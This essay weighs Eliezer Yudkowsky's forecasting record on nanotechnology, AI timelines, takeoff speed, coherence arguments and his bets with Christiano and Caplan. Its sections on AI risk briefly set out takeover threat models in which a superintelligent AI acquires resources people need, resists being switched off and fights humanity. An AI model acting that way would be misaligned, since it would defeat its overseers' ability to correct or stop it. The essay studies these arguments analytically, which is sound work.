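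3. A person's past forecasts about technology are evidence of how far to trust his current ones.
4. Yudkowsky has repeatedly made dramatic forecasts with more confidence than he had grounds for, and some of them failed.
5. He doesn't seem to have taken this into account, at least in public.
6. Points 4 and 5 at least cancel out the reasons in point 2.
7. So his risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time thinking about AI risk.

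Garfinkel still wanted people to read Yudkowsky's arguments, and he noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to defer to him. But how much weight readers give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk can make a big difference to their own. Suppose a dozen other well-informed people put the risk at 10% on average and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%. A reader who weights all thirteen equally gets about 17%, while one who gives Yudkowsky half the total weight gets about 55%. Garfinkel also thought readers should allow for an upward bias in Yudkowsky's estimates, which would lower both figures.

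Some years earlier, Garfinkel had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions to learn how the field began. He came away thinking that Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realized, yet he kept hearing that it was exceptionally good. He made some notes but did nothing with them until "Death with Dignity" came out. By then he thought a fair number of people were more frightened than they needed to be. He worried that this fear would distort decisions about which risks to work on, and that it was bad for the people themselves and for how outsiders saw them. His own estimate of the risk was a low to middling single-digit percentage, "with a lot of volatility", and he considered even that extremely high.

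He said that he had cherry-picked his examples and that a full survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He thinks cherry-picking is usually bad, even with a warning, but fair when the person is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. He also gave himself about a 50% chance of later wanting to correct something in the post.

One commenter thought the warning didn't solve the problem. Suppose everyone regards Alice as extremely moral, and an investigator sets out to list every bad thing she has done. The list won't be empty, but if it is milder than you expected, you should think better of her. A reader judging Garfinkel's list would need to know what the same search would find about someone else who had been publishing predictions since his teens. Nobody in the debate did that search, which would be hard because few people in the field left a written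 record of what they believed at twenty.

A little earlier that spring, a LessWrong user called Jotto999 had instead complained in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky had hardly any forecasts to check. Jotto999 thinks a forecaster has a track record only after publishing predictions in advance, with probabilities, worded clearly enough that people agree afterwards on whether they came true, and in large enough numbers to rule out luck. Otherwise the forecaster is like a financial pundit who always predicts trouble, refuses to say when, and takes credit every time the market falls. Yudkowsky had mocked the users of Metaculus, a site that scores people's probability forecasts, for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions", but he hadn't entered his own forecasts there.

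Yudkowsky had said he avoided giving dates for AI because he considered naming years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and feared that his stated probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions". He also worried about readers' mental health, though he admitted that he acted as if his median estimate for AI's arrival was well before 2050. Jotto999 answered that Yudkowsky would get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that he was not protecting people's mental health by withholding dates while repeatedly telling them they were doomed. Jotto999 did praise him for betting with the economist Bryan Caplan and, in a note added to the post, credited him with agreeing to another bet with Paul Christiano.

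Garfinkel's examples aren't a track record by Jotto999's standard either, because nobody could compute Yudkowsky's calibration from them. They may still be evidence about his habits of mind. Yudkowsky has little ground to object to this kind of evidence, since he had claimed credit for judgements just as informal, such as how well he did in the debate with Hanson.

### Nanotechnology by 2010

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to kill everyone. He meant machines that build things atom by atom, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler had popularized in the 1980s. Such machines could make almost anything, including weapons and copies of themselves. The usual fear was "grey goo", in which runaway copies consume the planet.

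In an essay he wrote mostly at 17 and last revised at about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He noted that researchers could already position single atoms and produce any DNA sequence they wanted, and he thought that a small file from the future describing the right protein would give us nanotechnology overnight. He wanted superintelligence to arrive first, "given the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" of nanotechnology.

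Yudkowsky was less precise about dates on a mailing list. In *Major Technologies* (1999), he expected "a major storm within the next 15 years" unless somebody built AI quickly. In the same exchange, continued in *Re: Major Technologies* (1999), he called nanotechnology a wild card that "could stay unplayed or enter the game at any time". He was much more certain about its effects, predicting that its first uses would be "entirely destructive" and that "someone will reduce the Earth to grey goo". Another member, Billy Brown, teased him about his pessimism and told him that the researchers Yudkowsky considered naive had thought hard about the danger.

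Yudkowsky also planned his life around the forecast. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he proposed building a "seed AI" before nanotechnology was developed. The AI would start out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesign itself. He set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005, and described this as "not the most likely date" but "the probable deadline for beating other, more destructive technologies into play". In case nanotechnology came first, he sketched space stations where a remnant of humanity could survive. The plan also called for a Singularity Institute, which he co-founded in 2000, so Garfinkel seems right that fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the reason for founding it.

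The year 2010 passed without any such machines. One commenter thought that holding this against Yudkowsky was like digging up someone's high-school essays, and shared some embarrassing teenage beliefs of their own, including that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode each year. The commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's website disowns his work from that period, and that critics can quote it only because he was honest enough to write it down. Someone else replied that disowning a bad prediction doesn't remove it from your record. That is true, but a forecaster who has understood a mistake is less likely to repeat it, so the disavowal should count for something.

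Bensinger conceded that Yudkowsky had been overconfident about when nanotechnology would arrive, though about as much as Drexler, and said that deferring to someone else who was wrong would be no excuse. He considered this fair evidence that Yudkowsky might expect new technologies too early. But he thought the fear itself was reasonable, because some people would want to destroy the world if they had the means. He also couldn't tell whether the "virtual certainty" referred to extinction or only to some misuse. The mailing-list messages suggest it referred to extinction, since grey goo on that scale would leave no survivors.

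Garfinkel rejected the comparison with school essays. He argued that many teenagers pick up silly opinions, but very few conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organization to deal with it, and talk as though they were the only person alive who could. He added that the old forecast is very similar to the current one, which makes it more relevant than most youthful mistakes. Bensinger, by contrast, thought worse of a student who believed something equally alarming and did nothing about it.

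Both are probably right, because they are judging different things. Acting on a frightening belief speaks well of Yudkowsky's character. It also shows that he held the belief firmly, and since the belief was wrong, this counts against his judgement as a forecaster.

### A transhuman AI by 2010

The second failed forecast was about his own project. In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently thought that his small team would build an AI more intelligent than any human. He expected its final version to reach that level "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The same paragraph includes the caveat that this is "only a guess".

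This was much sooner than he had expected a few years before. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, a message from November 1996, he put the Singularity, meaning the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, at about 2025. He assumed that a human brain needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, that the computers of the day could manage 10¹², and that their power doubled every eighteen months. The gap would then take about 25 years to close:

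log₂(10¹⁷ / 10¹²) × 1.5 years ≈ 16.6 × 1.5 ≈ 25 years

After that, computers would do the research, so each doubling would take half as long as the last. The series 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … adds up to three years, which gives a date of about 2024. He told the recipient that these arguments were "actually totally implausible".

By about 2001 he had changed his assumptions. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?* he wrote that he had cut his estimate of the computing power needed by "three or four orders of magnitude", and that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a cut of that size brings the date forward by 15 to 20 years, from 2025 to between 2005 and 2010. So one revised guess about the brain could account for the new forecast. Since he had just changed that guess by a factor of a thousand or more, he had good reason to give a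 much wider range than 2005 to 2020.

His view of how to build the AI changed even faster. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that a true mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. He wanted open-source programmers around the world to work on it, supported by a whole industry. After the institute opened in July 2000, he added a note that much of the document was obsolete and that a private research team would design the AI. He attributed the change mainly to a better understanding of the problem, citing his own theoretical work. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved "less tractable than expected".

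The programming language Flare was part of the project. In its 2001 documentation, Yudkowsky or a colleague promised that it would solve problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language". Gwern Branwen, a writer who has followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, found the premise ludicrous at the time and says almost no effort went into it.

The theory behind the AI was more serious. In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a book chapter on how a mind's parts fit together. By 2005 he had moved on to a successor theory, which he thought might mean the project would need only a very small number of brilliant people. He later wrote that he no longer considered the chapter's theory useful for building an AI from scratch, but still thought it was a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved.

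Garfinkel admitted that he hadn't properly read the chapter. He judged it mainly by whether anyone had built anything significant on it, and as far as he knew, nobody had. Branwen objected that Yudkowsky had never denied that other approaches could work, only that people could make them safe. He added that the safety problems Yudkowsky was writing about remain unsolved. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but not of the forecast, which required the approach to produce a working AI within a few years.

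The commenter who had brought up school essays also defended the wording here, saying that a range of 2005 to 2020, offered as "only a guess", sounded more like a 70% confidence interval than a 90% one. If so, one miss is fairly weak evidence of overconfidence. A well-calibrated person's 70% intervals miss three times in ten. Suppose an overconfident person's miss seven times in ten, and a reader starts out thinking Yudkowsky is equally likely to be either. After one miss, she should think it 70% likely that he is overconfident. A second, independent miss would raise that to about 84%, but the nanotechnology forecast wasn't independent, since both forecasts came from a belief that technology was about to speed up enormously.

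The same commenter argued that it wasn't crazy in 2000 to predict human-level AI by 2020. Another reader went further and counted Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast as a success, since it named 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to take off at a time when almost everyone else would have said nothing of the kind was in sight. Progress since then has made that guess look much better than the nanotechnology one. But it was a guess about when somebody would build such an AI, and in 2001 he expected his own tiny institute to do it.

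Bensinger conceded the most on this point. He noted that the original text was more hedged than Garfinkel's summary, though it still sounded overconfident to him. The dates bothered him less than the belief, which he called "very dumb", that the institute's first, unvetted idea would work. He didn't blame Yudkowsky for trying it, because trying is often the best way to learn that a strange idea won't work.

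Youth is a weaker excuse for the successor theory than for nanotechnology. Yudkowsky was somewhere between 22 and 26 when he described the theory, and his general disavowal covers only his work up to about 2002.

### Whether he admitted the mistakes

Garfinkel wrote that he trusted Yudkowsky's current judgement less because, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account. Bensinger pointed to Yudkowsky's 20,000-word series of essays about this period, with titles such as "My Childhood Death Spiral", "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" and "The Magnitude of His Own Folly". He asked which error people still wanted Yudkowsky to write about.

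Garfinkel had looked through the essays again. In his reading, Yudkowsky explains in them why he took so long to see that a superintelligence could be dangerous, and mainly faults his plan to build one for neglecting alignment. But Garfinkel wanted Yudkowsky to say that he had spent years expecting nanotechnology to kill everyone soon, that he had been wrong, and that he had changed how he forecast AI as a result.

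The difference matters because someone who failed to notice a danger should learn to worry more, while someone who was too sure that a danger was imminent should learn to be less sure the next time. Yudkowsky's essays could be completely sincere about the first mistake without addressing the second.

A commenter found a passage in which Yudkowsky discusses his early opinions on AI dates and nanotechnology, and read it as a plain admission that he had been really wrong, before he knew about cognitive biases or the value of probability distributions. The commenter granted that the passage was obscure. It annoyed another reader, who took Yudkowsky to be saying that nobody used probability distributions then because he hadn't yet told them to. If that reading is right, his clearest admission of youthful overconfidence also contained a boast. Someone else pointed out that Hanson had been writing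 about betting on scientific theories since 1990.

However, Garfinkel's charge can apply only to the two old forecasts, because Yudkowsky still believes the claims in the disputed examples and couldn't honestly confess to them as errors. On the old forecasts, Garfinkel seems mostly right. Yudkowsky has disowned them, but nobody in the debate produced a clear account of what he had learned from them about predicting disasters. Garfinkel contrasted him with Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who was publicly fairly dismissive of AI risk, changed his mind, and then wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong. Garfinkel counts that as evidence in favour of Karnofsky's future judgement.

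### Can survival count against a prediction of extinction?

One commenter objected that people shouldn't hold it against Yudkowsky that nanotechnology didn't kill us. If it had, no one would be left to give him credit, so a person who predicts extinction can only ever be seen to be wrong. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because people can observe only worlds where they survive.

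Another commenter replied with a story. Terrorists have tied you up with your friend Eli, who is 99% sure that a device across the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of going off each minute. Twelve hours later, nothing has happened. Eli then says he's pretty sure there is a bomb in the light fixture too, and the commenter asks whether you believe him.

Eli's 99% confidence that the device is a bomb means odds of 99 to 1. A real bomb would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of not exploding within ten minutes, so by then the odds should have fallen to about 1 to 10. After twelve hours, the chance that a real bomb would not have exploded is 1 in 2⁷²⁰. It is then practically certain that Eli was wrong about the device, and that is a reason to treat what he says about the light fixture with some suspicion.

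The objector conceded the point ("oops, I think") but was still uneasy, because even if Eli had been right about the bomb, he would have been dead before he could collect on a bet. It seems harsh to penalize people for predictions they had no reason to bet on, and it might discourage them from warning anybody. The objector wondered whether this was simply a sacrifice honest people make when they share a belief in doom.

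Someone else was willing to say that surviving tells you nothing about the bomb. The principle of conservation of expected evidence can seem to support this. Under this principle, if one possible result would lower your confidence, another must raise it. Here the other result is that you die, so you would have no confidence to raise. The commenter who told the story thought such cases showed that the principle fails for this sort of question, and offered another.

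You and Eli are touring a factory that makes real bombs one day and perfect replicas the next, and you don't know which day it is. One real bomb in a million is a dud. Eli drops one of the devices on its ignition button, and nothing happens. The odds were even before he dropped it, and by ordinary reasoning they are now a million to one that it's a replica day. It's hard to believe that they should still be even, because a person watching from a safe distance would be sure it was a replica, and you know everything that person knows.

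Humanity's survival counts against a prediction of extinction, and how much it counts depends on how confident the prediction was. Someone who gave extinction a 30% chance expected to survive, and should lose only a little credit when he does. Someone who gave it 99% should lose much more, because he thought survival had one chance in a hundred. The passages that Garfinkel and his critics argued over give no probability for extinction by nanotechnology, so nobody can work out exactly how much credit Yudkowsky should lose.

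The objection also doesn't apply to most of Yudkowsky's failed forecasts. He predicted that the technology would exist by 2010, and people could have seen it in a laboratory before anyone misused it. He also expected his AI project to save humanity, and if it had, people would have been alive to see that he was right.

### What Garfinkel took back

After the debate, Garfinkel posted a comment on what he had got right and wrong. He still believed that the failed forecasts at least balanced Yudkowsky's experience and originality. But he admitted that he had done little to show this, and that it would be fair to call his central thesis "importantly under-supported". If he rewrote the post, he would either defend the thesis properly or present the post as "some evidence about the reliability of Yudkowsky's risk estimates". This amounts to withdrawing point 6 until he had an argument for it. Without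 that point, the forecasts are a reason to discount what Yudkowsky says, but they don't show by how much.

He also regretted not explaining how he had chosen his examples. He had meant to claim that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. Then he realized that he had used the first cases that came to mind and couldn't defend such a broad claim, so he dropped it and called the examples cherry-picked. But in the same comment he again described the post as giving evidence about "each stage" of the career, and a reader objected that the only two strong examples came from one very early stage. This seriously weakens his case, because someone who was wildly overconfident at 21 and has been careful ever since would have the same two failures on his record.

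He said he would also reword his discussion of takeoff and either qualify or remove an example about coherence arguments, which use theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave.

Garfinkel stood by the rest of his argument. He thought that people should publicly discuss the track records of influential thinkers, and Bensinger strongly agreed, though he disliked how Garfinkel had done it. Garfinkel also maintained that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Some critics had answered that originality matters more than calibration, but Garfinkel didn't think that the first person to take an idea seriously is necessarily the best judge of whether it's true. He argued that pioneers get attached to their theories and are sometimes early because they are too confident, while people who resisted an idea and later accepted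 it have at least shown that they can change their minds.

Garfinkel also did not think Yudkowsky's good influence on the world was much of a reason to defer to him. He asked readers to imagine that Yudkowsky had written all the same things but never published them, and that a freak magnetic storm had then planted the ideas in his would-be readers' heads. Yudkowsky would have had no influence, but Garfinkel thought his estimates would deserve exactly as much trust as they do now. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the real Yudkowsky, unlike the imagined one, had shown by publishing that he thought the ideas were important, which was itself a judgement he could get right or wrong.

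## The disputed forecasts and judgements

Garfinkel cites two forecasts that were clearly wrong, and Yudkowsky made both when he was about twenty. To argue that Yudkowsky stayed overconfident afterwards, Garfinkel had to use judgements that people still dispute. Other critics have added disputed judgements from physics and philosophy. As of late 2026, AI has advanced far enough to settle parts of the argument.

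### The debate with Robin Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson, who both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, argued about how suddenly AI would take off. People call this the FOOM debate, after Yudkowsky's word for an AI rapidly improving itself. The book version is 741 pages long.

Yudkowsky pictured a small team of programmers, much like the AI teams of the day, finding deep new insights and writing an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. Each improvement would make the AI better at finding the next one, and it would soon be far more capable than everyone else combined. He called this scenario "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed.

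Hanson asked about economic output rising by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, which would mean doubling every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky said that didn't sound right, except perhaps at the end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected that pushing an AI to the critical point would take some years, and that the AI would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology and by several more afterwards. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", which is roughly what people now call data.

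In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel wrote that such an extreme forecast needed very strong reasons, and that he had found four weak ones. The first two were that a person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte and that the brain doesn't look very complicated compared with a computer's operating system. The third was that a fairly small change in brain architecture seems to separate humans from chimpanzees, yet humans are better at every branch of science. The fourth was that natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind.

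People who know the debate well disagree about who won it. Garfinkel thought Hanson's side fitted the following decade better, though he didn't think Hanson had done well either. Gwern Branwen was "amazed" that anyone could look at modern AI and consider Hanson strongly vindicated. Oliver Habryka called Yudkowsky's position approximately correct and said Paul Christiano had described Hanson's predictions as looking particularly bad. Christiano replied in the thread that he had said this only about Hanson's dates for AI. He thought the world looked more like Hanson's picture on whether progress would be continuous and whether one project would leave all the others behind. Habryka edited his comment. Yudkowsky has claimed that he came off better than Hanson.

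Much of this disagreement comes from scoring different claims, and Yudkowsky's record on them is uneven.

Yudkowsky was wrong about computing power. Nobody has built anything like a general AI in a basement. The research group Epoch AI estimates in "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months" (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026" (September 2026) puts the largest data center at 946 megawatts, enough to power about 47 million human brains at roughly 20 watts each.

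In his argument from the genome, Yudkowsky was right that an AI program could be short, but he seems to have concluded too quickly that running it would also take little computing. Garfinkel was willing to accept that about ten million lines of code could be enough to train a system with a person's abilities. But a short program can still need an enormous amount of computing to learn anything. That is roughly what happened, since the core of a modern AI system takes very little code and a great deal of hardware.

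*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post that scores the debate claim by claim, also sides with Hanson here. A commenter objected that if modern AI chips had been sent back to 2008, researchers might have invented today's methods a little faster, but if only the scientific papers had been sent back, they might have got very far very quickly. This may well be right, and it would mean that ideas matter more than the post allowed. Yudkowsky's basement prediction would still be wrong, because it was about what people would need to build AI, and they have needed a lot of chips.

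Even Rob Bensinger of MIRI concedes most of this. He thinks Yudkowsky gave too much probability to clean, understandable AI designs and too little to messy, brute-force ones, and therefore underestimated how much computing power AI would need and overestimated the importance of an AI rewriting itself.

**General systems.** Yudkowsky did better on whether intelligence would come from a few general methods or from many specialized parts. Hanson had spoken well of Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by typing in facts by hand. Yudkowsky thought it was "bogus" apart from some simple mathematics. The scorer considers Yudkowsky obviously right, and notes that Hanson had partly changed his mind by 2011. One reader went further in a comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, and suggested that deep learning couldn't have worked at all on Hanson's model, because each skill was supposed to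 need its own custom engineering.

Branwen was mainly referring to this. He described AI as a handful of very simple architectures that keep absorbing whole fields of research, whereas Hanson had expected separate small models built by experts in each subject. Branwen's description has held up well, since people in 2026 use the same language models to write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions.

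But Yudkowsky didn't foresee that deep learning would be the general method. Bensinger marks him down for this relative to Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, who went on to help lead Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2021 that deep learning had scaled and generalized "much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had argued for in the debate. He took this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than he expects, but it could equally be a sign that his detailed pictures of the future aren't reliable.

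According to Habryka's summary, Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last weeks to months, Christiano expected a few years and Hanson expected decades. Christiano thought this was unfair to Hanson, whose 1998 essay on growth also allowed for a fairly sudden jump to an economy that doubles every month.

The best current measurements come from the evaluator METR, in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026). METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a timeline of decades looks much too slow. But progress has also been fairly steady and spread across several competing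 companies, which is closer to Christiano's picture than to Yudkowsky's.

The self-improvement Yudkowsky described has partly begun, at a huge company with huge data centers. "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes and the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (The News International, November 2026).

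None of this rules out a sudden jump later. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that his firm prediction applies to AI well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest mathematicians of the twentieth century, and that he was less sure about anything below it. This view is reasonable, but gradual progress up to that level can't refute it, so he can't claim much credit if progress is gradual.

### Were the early arguments good enough?

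Garfinkel's fourth example concerns the case for AI risk that Yudkowsky had made by the early 2010s. Garfinkel thought it pointed to a real danger but had important gaps, whereas Yudkowsky wrote as if it were close to decisive. In particular, Garfinkel thought the case depended on a fast takeoff, in which one AI surpasses everything else within days and its makers have no chance to notice and fix a mistake. They would have many chances if progress took decades. He pointed out that most researchers in the field now give less weight to a fast takeoff than they did when they joined.

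Habryka couldn't remember anyone saying that the argument needed a fast takeoff. He thought it made little difference whether AI took a week or four years to go from human level to far beyond it, since we would probably be in serious trouble in both cases. Garfinkel answered with Yudkowsky's 2016 exchange with Bryan Caplan, where Yudkowsky listed three claims:

1. An intelligent machine can have almost any goal.
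2. A machine with almost any goal has reasons to take resources that people need.
3. AI may gain in ability very rapidly, or end up with a very large advantage, or both.

Yudkowsky concluded that together they made unfriendly AI a critical problem. Garfinkel also cited MIRI's writings of the period, with titles like "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" and "Facing the Intelligence Explosion". Habryka then agreed that the classic arguments assumed a takeoff of between a week and ten years. Most of that range is slow compared with what Yudkowsky described to Hanson.

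Another reader complained that the three claims don't imply anything with high probability. That is true of the claims as stated, since the first is only that a machine can have bad goals and the third only that a rapid gain is possible. To estimate a probability, you also have to estimate how likely a bad goal is and how likely people are to catch it in time.

In his later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel pointed out that a number of people had become more sympathetic to a slow takeoff once others published arguments for it. He took this as evidence that the earlier case for a sudden takeoff had left out things it should have dealt with. Bensinger defended Yudkowsky's earlier confidence. He thought Yudkowsky didn't need to wait for the later debate to expect a very sudden takeoff, because anyone could already see how powerful general intelligence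 had been in human history and how badly human brains do many kinds of thinking.

Yudkowsky recalls that his p(doom) at the time was around 50%, which weakens Garfinkel's charge, because someone who considers an argument decisive would usually give a higher probability. Geoffrey Hinton, who had no part in these debates, has since put the risk above 50%. Garfinkel therefore has a better case against the tone of the early writing than against the number, although agreement between two people doesn't show that the number is right.

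Yudkowsky's side has also stopped relying on a fast takeoff. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, notes that the main argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't depend on how quickly AI takes off. This supports Habryka's view that the argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. It also supports Garfinkel's view that the early version needed more work, since MIRI's people spent the next decade doing that work.

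### Coherence arguments

The fifth example is more technical. It concerns a family of theorems about rational choice, of which the best known is by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose someone can rank any two gambles and the rankings obey a few conditions. One is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The theorem then says that there is a way of assigning a number u to each outcome, called its utility, such that

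the person prefers gamble A to gamble B exactly when E[u(A)] > E[u(B)]

where E is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In other words, the person acts as if maximizing expected utility.

A standard defence of these conditions is that you can exploit anyone who breaks them. If I prefer an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, you can charge me a penny for each swap. After three swaps I have my original fruit and three fewer pennies.

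Yudkowsky put an argument of this kind near the start of a 2016 introduction to AI risk. Many listeners took it to mean roughly that a very intelligent AI won't let people exploit it, so it will look to us like something maximizing a utility function. On their reading, anything that maximizes a utility function wants resources and doesn't want anyone to switch it off, so the AI will fight us.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, disputed the middle of this chain of reasoning on the grounds that the theorem doesn't restrict what the utility function is about. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it twitches the way it does and 0 to every other history. Yet it doesn't try to acquire resources or avoid being unplugged. Since such a function exists for any behaviour, coherence in this sense is almost no evidence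 about whether a machine is dangerous.

Garfinkel agreed with Shah and counted the episode as another case of Yudkowsky overrating an argument. Shah then commented on Garfinkel's post that his objection was narrower than people thought. He believed that nearly everyone who spent an hour on it agreed with it. But he had some sympathy for a different argument. The argument is that we will build AI systems to get things done, and a good way to do that is to have beliefs about the world and goals to pursue in it, so our systems will probably have both. If the goals are bad, we are in trouble. Shah found this argument less convincing than Yudkowsky seems to.

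Shah thought the 2016 talk would lead most people to the bad argument, and said that similar rhetoric had misled him for a while. But he said Yudkowsky might have meant the better argument and lost some of it when he shortened it for a talk. Habryka, who had spent more than five hours on the question with Shah and others, said that as far as he could tell, neither Yudkowsky nor anyone else at MIRI had argued for the misunderstood version. Bensinger cited an essay in which Katja Grace argues that coherence still exerts some force towards goal-directed behaviour.

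After these comments Garfinkel said he might drop the example, and he probably should have. It shows that Yudkowsky explained something badly, or at least too briefly, to an audience inclined to trust him. That is a harm of deference, since even Shah believed the wrong version for some time, but the example is poor evidence that Yudkowsky believed it himself.

The argument from usefulness has held up better than the one from von Neumann's theorem. Companies now sell AI agents on their ability to pursue a goal for hours without help, and they could foresee demand for this without the theorem.

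### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Nobody can score most of these disputes, so Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a question that would be settled soon and on which their forecasts differed. They found this surprisingly difficult, as their conversations, published by MIRI in late 2021, show. Christiano offered odds on a few years of economic growth above 10% a year before 2045, but admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until just before the world ended.

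Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Contestants get six problems over two days, and gold usually takes four or five correct solutions. At the time, the forecast on the site Metaculus was about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this was too low. He said his probability was "at least 16%", but that he would have to look into it before going higher. Christiano's first estimate was below 4%. He raised it to 8% after looking at past problems and medal cut-offs and seeing that some years had several problems a machine could grind through.

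Christiano restated the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the IMO could win gold under the contest's time limits. Christiano and Yudkowsky staked credibility rather than money. Under Christiano's scoring rule, if an event happens, the evidence favours whoever gave it the higher probability, by the ratio of the two probabilities, with a ratio of 2 worth one bit.

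| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI can win gold | 16% | 8% | 2.0 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No AI can | 84% | 92% | about 1.1 | about ⅛ bit to Christiano |

In July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold level at that year's contest. Google DeepMind announced the same result within days. Each system solved five of the six problems.

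It is less clear whether this met the exact terms. One commenter thought it didn't quite count but was very close to a win for Yudkowsky, and a prediction market on the question had jumped to 93%. Another commenter thought it qualified, because Yudkowsky had at one point spoken only of "the technical capability existing by the end of 2025". On the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said the 8% was for a stricter definition borrowed from an existing AI challenge, which required publicly released systems and proofs a computer could check. The 2025 models were unreleased and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, but it would be petty to deny Yudkowsky the win on those grounds. A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores (AFP, "AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest", July 2026).

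Christiano did better on a side question, whether an AI would solve the hardest problem, to which he had given a 4% chance. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* defines the hardest problem as usually problem 6, with exceptions for years when a different problem was likely to be harder for machines. In 2025 neither company's system solved problem 6. A Google DeepMind system solved it in 2024, but that year problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under Christiano's rule problem 3 was the hardest, and the system failed to solve it. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this question.

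The result was therefore about one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. A reader who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, or 67% to 33%. Christiano originally recommended this shift in the post. One reader told him it was far too strong, given that neither man had spent much effort on the question, and suggested a shift of about 5%. Christiano agreed that a reader could reasonably update very little and moved the figure to a footnote. Even if each win counted as a full bit, a reader would need between six and seven of them, on unrelated questions, to move from equal trust to 99 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour.

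Yudkowsky thought AI would probably fall short. His 16% meant odds of about 5 to 1 against the result he gets credit for predicting. One commenter would have taken his side of the bet for different reasons, and believed that most people working in deep learning would have given an even higher probability.

How impressive it is to have been less wrong than Christiano depends on how other forecasters did. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, were among the furthest off. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were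 slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, and had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

Against that background, neither Christiano's miss nor Yudkowsky's win looks remarkable. Anyone who leaned towards faster progress would have beaten the cautious forecasters in these years, whatever their reasons. Todd's results also count against deferring to the superforecasters instead, since on AI progress the superforecasters were further from the truth than people in the field. But Todd's scores cover only forecasts of what AI can do and how much money it makes, so they don't bear on Yudkowsky's unusual claim, which is about what happens to humanity afterwards.

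### The bet with Bryan Caplan

Yudkowsky does have one wager on the end of the world. In 2017 Caplan paid him $100. If unaligned AI has not wiped out humanity by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect if he was right and the world ended. The bet works like a loan that Yudkowsky must repay only if the world survives.

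It tells us less about his beliefs than one might hope. Doubling in thirteen years works out at about 5.5% interest a year on top of inflation:

2^(1/13) ≈ 1.055

Someone who could borrow elsewhere at no real interest should take Caplan's offer only if he thinks doom by 2030 is more than 50% likely, but someone who would happily borrow at 5.5% should take it even if he thinks doom is impossible. $100 is also small enough to bet for fun. Yudkowsky joked that he was trying to use Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets to save the world.

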